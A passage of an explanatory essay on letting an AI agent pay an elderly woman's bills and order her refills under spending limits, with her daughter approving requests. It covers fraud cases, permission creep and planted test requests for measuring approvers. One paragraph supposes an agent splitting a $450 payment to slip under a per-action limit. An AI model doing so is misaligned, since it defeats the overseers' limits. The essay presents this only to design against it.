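- **Stopping:** Ruth or Ana can stop any part at once, by tapping a button or telling the agent.
- **Record:** Ruth can see everything. Ana sees the bills, refills and overall total, but not where the taxis went.

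The $900 limit applies to any 30-day period because a limit that reset on the first of the month would let the agent spend $900 on January 31 and another $900 on February 1. The most the agent can spend in any 90 days is $2,700. The separate account resets on the first, so it is only a backup to this limit.

The table runs three actions through these limits. In each case, the agent has already spent $500 in the past 30 days.

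| Check | $262 gas bill | $190 to the electricity company's "new billing partner" | $10 refill of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the payee on the list? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it $250 or less? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the 30-day total $900 or less? | Yes, $762 | Yes, $690 | Yes, $510 |
| Is it before March 7? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the drug and dose the same? | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes |
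| Result | Ask Ana | Ask Ana, then wait 24 hours if she adds the payee | Order it |

The gas bill is genuine, so the limit has stopped a payment that should go through. The delay does little harm, because the bill isn't due for two weeks and Ana can compare it with last January's.

The billing partner is a fraud. The amount looks ordinary, and the email threatens to cut off the power that night. The agent can't pay a new payee, however convincing the email is. Ana calls the number on an old bill and learns that the company has no such partner. If the email had fooled her too, the 24-hour wait would have given her until the next day to find out.

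The refill meets every limit, but it is the dangerous one. On Tuesday, after Ruth had two dizzy spells, her doctor called and told her to stop taking lisinopril, but she forgot the call. The pharmacy still has the prescription on file, so on Thursday the agent orders the same tablets at the same dose. If Ruth takes them, she could faint and break a hip.

This sort of error already happens without AI agents. *Pharmacy Dispensing of Electronically Discontinued Medications* (Allen and Sequist, 2012) found that pharmacies still dispensed about 1.5% of the drugs that doctors at a Massachusetts medical group had stopped in their electronic records. A lower spending limit would not help, because Ruth's refill costs $10. The doctor's office would have to cancel the prescription at the pharmacy, or the agent would have to check Ruth's current medication list with the clinic before each refill. Ana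 could ask for both in December, before anything has gone wrong.

### How good limits go bad

Limits can be too broad from the start. "Household spending" might include a sofa, and a permitted supermarket may sell televisions and gift cards, which scammers like because they are hard to trace. Even without a scam, the agent may buy the wrong thing within its limits. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV or a laptop for a customer who hadn't fully explained what she needed. The models failed 42.8% of the attempts, and the best one failed about 18%. Ruth's weekly groceries are easier because she has bought them before, but a limit of "up to $250 at this supermarket" would not stop the agent from buying the wrong food.

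An agent can get around a limit on each action by splitting a payment. If the phone company wrongly bills Ruth $450, the agent could pay $225 today and $225 tomorrow, perhaps because its task is to clear the balance. The limits should count all payments toward one bill as a single payment. The $900 monthly total would not catch this unless other payments had already used up much of it.

Even a clear permission can stop making sense when something unforeseen happens. If Ruth goes into the hospital for two weeks, the agent could keep ordering groceries within its limits while eight bags of food spoil on her doorstep. No family can list every possible surprise, but it can list events that pause the permission, such as a hospital stay, a fall, a new diagnosis or a change of address. Ruth's death also has to stop the agent, because Ana's power of attorney would end at that moment.

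Consent can also become outdated without any major event. By February, Ruth may have fallen out with the taxi firm or forgotten that she agreed to the arrangement. When the limits expire in March, she and Ana will have to discuss them only if renewing takes more than a tap. About two weeks beforehand, the agent could list what it has spent, which requests the limits stopped and what has changed, and Ruth and Ana could review the list together. Waiting until March 7 would be risky because an apixaban refill might be due on March 8.

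Permissions also tend to grow. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". For shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, the program saves that answer as a lasting rule for the project. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026, and that this share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

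Many of these rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed something nearly equivalent, such as any program written in Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case about 48% of active users had in effect let the agent run almost any command, or only of those who had made a rule, in which case about 24% had. These users were working with code, not acting for a relative, and some were probably using isolated machines where a mistake did little harm. But they knew far more about what they were allowing than Ana knows about annuities.

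Two of Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Code would also work for families. Claude Code offers a lasting permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow. When the automated check is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest permission rules and keeps narrow ones. Ruth's agent could similarly offer "pay this plumber up to $200 for the next 30 days" but never "don't ask again about tradespeople".

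### One careful decision or many quick ones

Ruth's routine actions are seven grocery orders and taxi rides a week and five bills and refills a month, or about 105 actions over 90 days. If Ana spent a minute on each, she would spend about an hour and three quarters in small interruptions. Writing the limits may take just as long, but she can do it in one sitting with Ruth, with the statements in front of them.

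Limits stop a harmful action only if it breaks them, while approval requests stop one only if Ana recognizes the harm. If Ana caught 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, limits would have to block more than about one harmful action in seven to do better. If she caught 60%, as Yan's participants did, the limits would have to block more than three in five. Nobody has measured what share of an agent's harmful actions would break a family's limits, so it's unclear which would stop more. But Ana may be less likely to catch a harmful request by the 105th action, while the limits would work as well as they did on the first.

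Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, but that doesn't prove they judge plans well. In the study by He and colleagues, most lay participants trusted flawed plans, so Ana could review a bad rule carefully and still approve it.

Setting the limits all at once makes it practical to get an expert's help in writing them. Ana can't ask a pharmacist about every refill for three months, but she can take the whole medication list to one in December and ask which events should pause each drug. An adviser who charged $150 to review the money limits would cost about $1.43 for each of the 105 actions. For a lay approver, this access to expert help may be the best argument for pre-authorization.

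The argument against pre-authorization is that Ana decides before she knows the facts. In December, she could not have known that a doctor would stop the lisinopril in January. A request at the time of the refill might have prompted her to ask Ruth how she was feeling, and Ruth might have mentioned the dizzy spells. Pre-authorization therefore suits actions that rarely become a bad idea between the signing and the payment, such as paying the gas bill. It suits refills less well, and Ruth and Ana could reasonably let that part of the permission expire after 30 days instead of 90.

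## Checking whether the relative's review works

When the permissions expire in March, Ana will have answered about 39 requests. The app might show that she approved 38 of them, but that number is almost no help in judging whether she protected Ruth.

A relative's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch harmful requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, a perfect approver refuses the 100 harmful ones and approves the other 9,900, for an approval rate of 99%. An approver who refuses 100 requests at random also approves 99%, but lets through about 99 of the 100 harmful ones. Someone who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%, only one percentage point above the perfect approver's.

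The catch rate and the wrongful refusal rate do distinguish these approvers. The perfect approver catches 100% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0% of sound ones, while the random approver scores 1% on both. Both rates are needed to judge an approver, because one who refuses everything catches every harmful request, and one who approves everything never refuses a sound one.

Even trained people differ a lot in how readily they object. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 airport screeners. Some almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a test image, while one did so 19% of the time. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

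d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell harmful requests from sound ones. Yan's lay participants, who caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 6% of sound ones, had a d′ of about 1.8. An approver who caught 80% and wrongly refused 17% would also score about 1.8, so she would be more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Ruth might prefer the more suspicious approver for transfers to strangers and the less suspicious one for taxis.

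### A test request that can never go through

The catch rate is hard to measure from real requests because nobody knows at the time which ones are harmful. Airports address this problem with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing the same with approvals, by planting known errors among the real requests while reviewers handle their normal workload.

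Ana and Ruth should both agree to the tests beforehand, without knowing when they will come. The company should send each test as a separate message with no payment or order behind it, so that approving it has no effect. The tests should not delay any real request.

A test might also lead Ana to act outside the app. If the test shows new bank details for the plumber, she ought to ring him, and then he has to deal with a problem that doesn't exist. The app should therefore reveal the test as soon as she refuses, presses "not sure" or taps a phone number, and count any of these as a catch.

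The wording of a planted request has to be realistic. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) cites a study in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images at one airport looked artificial. But some realistic requests would be cruel, so a planted request should never invent an illness or an arrest, or attribute a wish to Ruth. If Ana reads that her mother wants to send $3,000 to a man she met online, she may keep worrying even after the app explains that the request was a test.

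*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long program of fake phishing emails at a company. Employees got about one a month, with at most ten in the year and no template repeated. A family could test Ana on the same schedule, though ten tests would still be a lot for her. If one in 50 of her 156 real requests a year is harmful, she would see ten fake dangers and about three real ones, and might start to assume that anything odd is a test. Buser and colleagues describe a related problem at airports, where a screener who learns that a bag contained no test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. When Ana refuses a real request, the message telling her it was not a test must not imply that she can now approve it.

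### Whether planted cases keep people alert

Nobody seems to have tried this with relatives. The evidence comes from professional screeners, employees and laboratory volunteers, and it is mixed.

The case for planting starts with evidence that people often miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a later experiment, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long run of mostly harmless bags with short bursts in which half the bags held a target and people were told whether they were right. This kept the miss rate down between bursts. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it was the only one of seven remedies that worked, but it also increased false alarms.

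Professionals seem to have gained more. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that airport screeners improved during a burst of frequent threats and stayed sharper when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe say that this study and one of cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples, found a real gain in d′. But they say the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen cases. Ana would take about three months to answer that many requests, and nobody knows whether the effect would last that long.

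Chen and Howe tested planted targets with volunteers in their late teens or twenties, who searched noisy images for faint letters or blurred discs that stood in for tumors. In one arrangement, two people read every image. In the other, one person did the first reading, and openly announced planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Planting raised both hits and false alarms, without convincing evidence that people could tell the images apart any better, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But they compared planting with using a second reader, so their result doesn't prove that planted cases are useless to someone working alone. To reach 44%, Ana would need more than two fake dangers a week alongside her three real requests, which no family would tolerate.

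Simulated phishing is closer to Ana's situation, because the tests are occasional and arrive during other work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomized trial with more than 19,500 health-care employees. Those who saw a lesson after clicking a link in a fake email failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw an error page. Both groups got the fake emails, so the trial measured the effect of the lesson but couldn't show whether the tests themselves kept people alert.

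In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a phishing study of 4,554 employees, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found that a message that only warned of consequences worked as well as a lesson, so the benefit seems to come from the periodic reminder. Rewards for reporting didn't help. They also concluded that people fall for phishing more from inattention than from ignorance. A reminder might therefore help Ana notice a changed account number, but it won't teach her what apixaban does.

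Feedback after a mistake can also lead to more mistakes. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months. The half who were sent to a training page after a mistake made 2,730 dangerous mistakes, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing-test campaigns at a university and estimated that failing one test and seeing the page that followed raised the chance of failing the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect largely disappeared when the page clearly encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

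The feedback Ana gets should therefore be short and tell her what to do next time: "This was a test. The account number was new. Next time, call the number on an old bill." It shouldn't suggest that the company would have caught the mistake for her. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the people who perceived a risk said afterward that they would be more cautious, but the phishing results are a good reason not to rely on such promises.

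On this evidence, planted requests are worth using mainly to measure approvers. Any gain in alertness is likely to be small.

### Why one family can't measure itself

Suppose Ana gets ten tests in a year and catches two. Her measured catch rate is 20%, but luck plays a large part in so few tests. If her true catch rate is p, the chance that she catches two or fewer is:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸

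The chance of catching two or fewer falls to 2.5% when p is about 56%, and the chance of catching two or more is roughly 2.5% when p is about 3%. The usual 95% range for p therefore runs from about 3% to 56%, so Ana could be barely looking or catching more than half.

Airports have far more data. Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners to find how many images it takes before differences in score mostly reflect differences between people. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of 0.9, which is better when a score has consequences for someone, took 481 images on average, or 48 years of testing for Ana at ten tests a year.

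Several misses in a row can still be informative. If half of all approvers catch 60% of tests and the other half catch 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, then one miss raises the chance that Ana belongs to the weaker half from 50% to 68%. Three misses in a row raise it to 91%. The split is invented, but it suggests that a family should ignore one missed test and act after three in a row.

The company can measure approvers much better by pooling. If 1,000 families take one test each and 200 catch it, the margin of error is:

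1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Testing 1,000 families once gives a better estimate of how often approvers fail than testing 100 families ten times, because the same people tend to fail repeatedly. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 20% of people who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't, and most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. The pooled failure rate describes approvers in general, and an individual approver such as Ana may be much better or worse.

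Measuring the wrongful refusal rate requires a different method. The company could give professionals as much time and information as they need to review a random sample of real requests, including ones the relatives refused. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests judging past cases in this way and comparing the results with the reviewers' decisions under their usual workload. The sample would also reveal harmful requests that relatives approved.

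The company should publish both rates, with their margins of error and the number of families. It should give separate figures for requests the person didn't want, requests that were unsound and requests that weren't genuine, because the average could be good even if relatives caught almost no drug interactions. It should also say how many tests got no answer and how many families declined to take part.

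The catch rate also depends on how difficult the tests are. In Ho and colleagues' trial, under 2% of employees fell for a fake password email, while about 30% fell for one about vacation policy. A company could therefore improve its published catch rate by writing easier tests. Someone outside the company should choose the tests, and the company should release old ones so that others can judge their difficulty.

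Even honest test scores will probably overstate how well approvers catch real problems. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did well on projected images also did better when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, which is good evidence that planted tests measure something useful. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones.

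### Warning signs in ordinary use

A family can also learn from how Ana answers real requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The table adds signs that suit a relative. The responses are untested suggestions.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | First response |
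|---|---|---|
| Ana approves a 120-word request in four seconds, though reading it takes about 30 | She and Ruth had already discussed it | Send fewer requests, and put the unusual fact first |
| She asks no questions for three months, even about large sums | The requests were clear | Send medical, tax and legal requests to a professional first |
| She approves payments after 11 at night | It is her only free time | Hold requests that can wait until the next evening |
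| Requests go unanswered for days | It is exam season at her school | Bring in the stand-in |
| A loss comes to light after she approved it | Nobody could have seen it from the request | Narrow the limits, or send that kind of action to a professional |

None of these signs is strong evidence on its own. Yan's participants, for example, decided quickly and still did fairly well. A change in Ana's habits is more informative than any single fast answer.

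The timing figures also become unreliable if Ana knows they are used to assess her, because she can leave a request open while she makes dinner and then approve it unread. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this, and about turning the monitoring into surveillance.

Losses are better evidence, but some take much longer to discover than others. If Ana paid a forged invoice, the real contractor will ask for his money within weeks. An avoidable tax bill may appear the following April, and the arbitration clause will go unnoticed unless Ruth tries to sue. A year with no known losses therefore doesn't show that the reviews worked.

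Ana should stop being the approver if the signs persist, or she keeps missing tests, after the family has cut the requests and brought in help. The family should end the arrangement sooner if she has approved payments that benefited her and can't explain them. The agent can then treat her requests as it would if she had resigned.

### What testing does to a family

Workplace phishing tests can leave people feeling judged or ashamed. Lain and colleagues cite research on stress, fatigue and mistrust between staff and security teams, and mention that employees who dislike the tests may fail them on purpose. In interviews that Ho and colleagues cite, however, employees welcomed the chance to practice. But those employees were at work, whereas Ana is helping her mother without pay, in a role that already strains her.

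The results could also hurt Ana. If $18,000 goes missing and the log shows that she failed four tests, her brother Paul and the company could easily argue that she was at fault. By default, only Ana should see her own results. The company should remove her name before pooling them and promise in its terms not to use them against her in a dispute. If it refuses to promise this, she would be sensible to decline the tests.

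Ana and Ruth could practice openly instead. Every three months they could go through ten invented requests together, half of them harmful, and check the answers as they go. This resembles the bursts that helped airport screeners, and it doesn't deceive anyone. Ruth can also say which requests she would have wanted Ana to refuse. Open practice can't show how Ana handles a request that arrives between two lessons on a Tuesday. The company would still need hidden tests for that, but it could run them with families who volunteer.

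*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends that people keep making some decisions themselves so that they don't lose the skill. Ana could pay the gas bill by hand once a quarter. It would take her five minutes, and she would know what a normal bill looks like.
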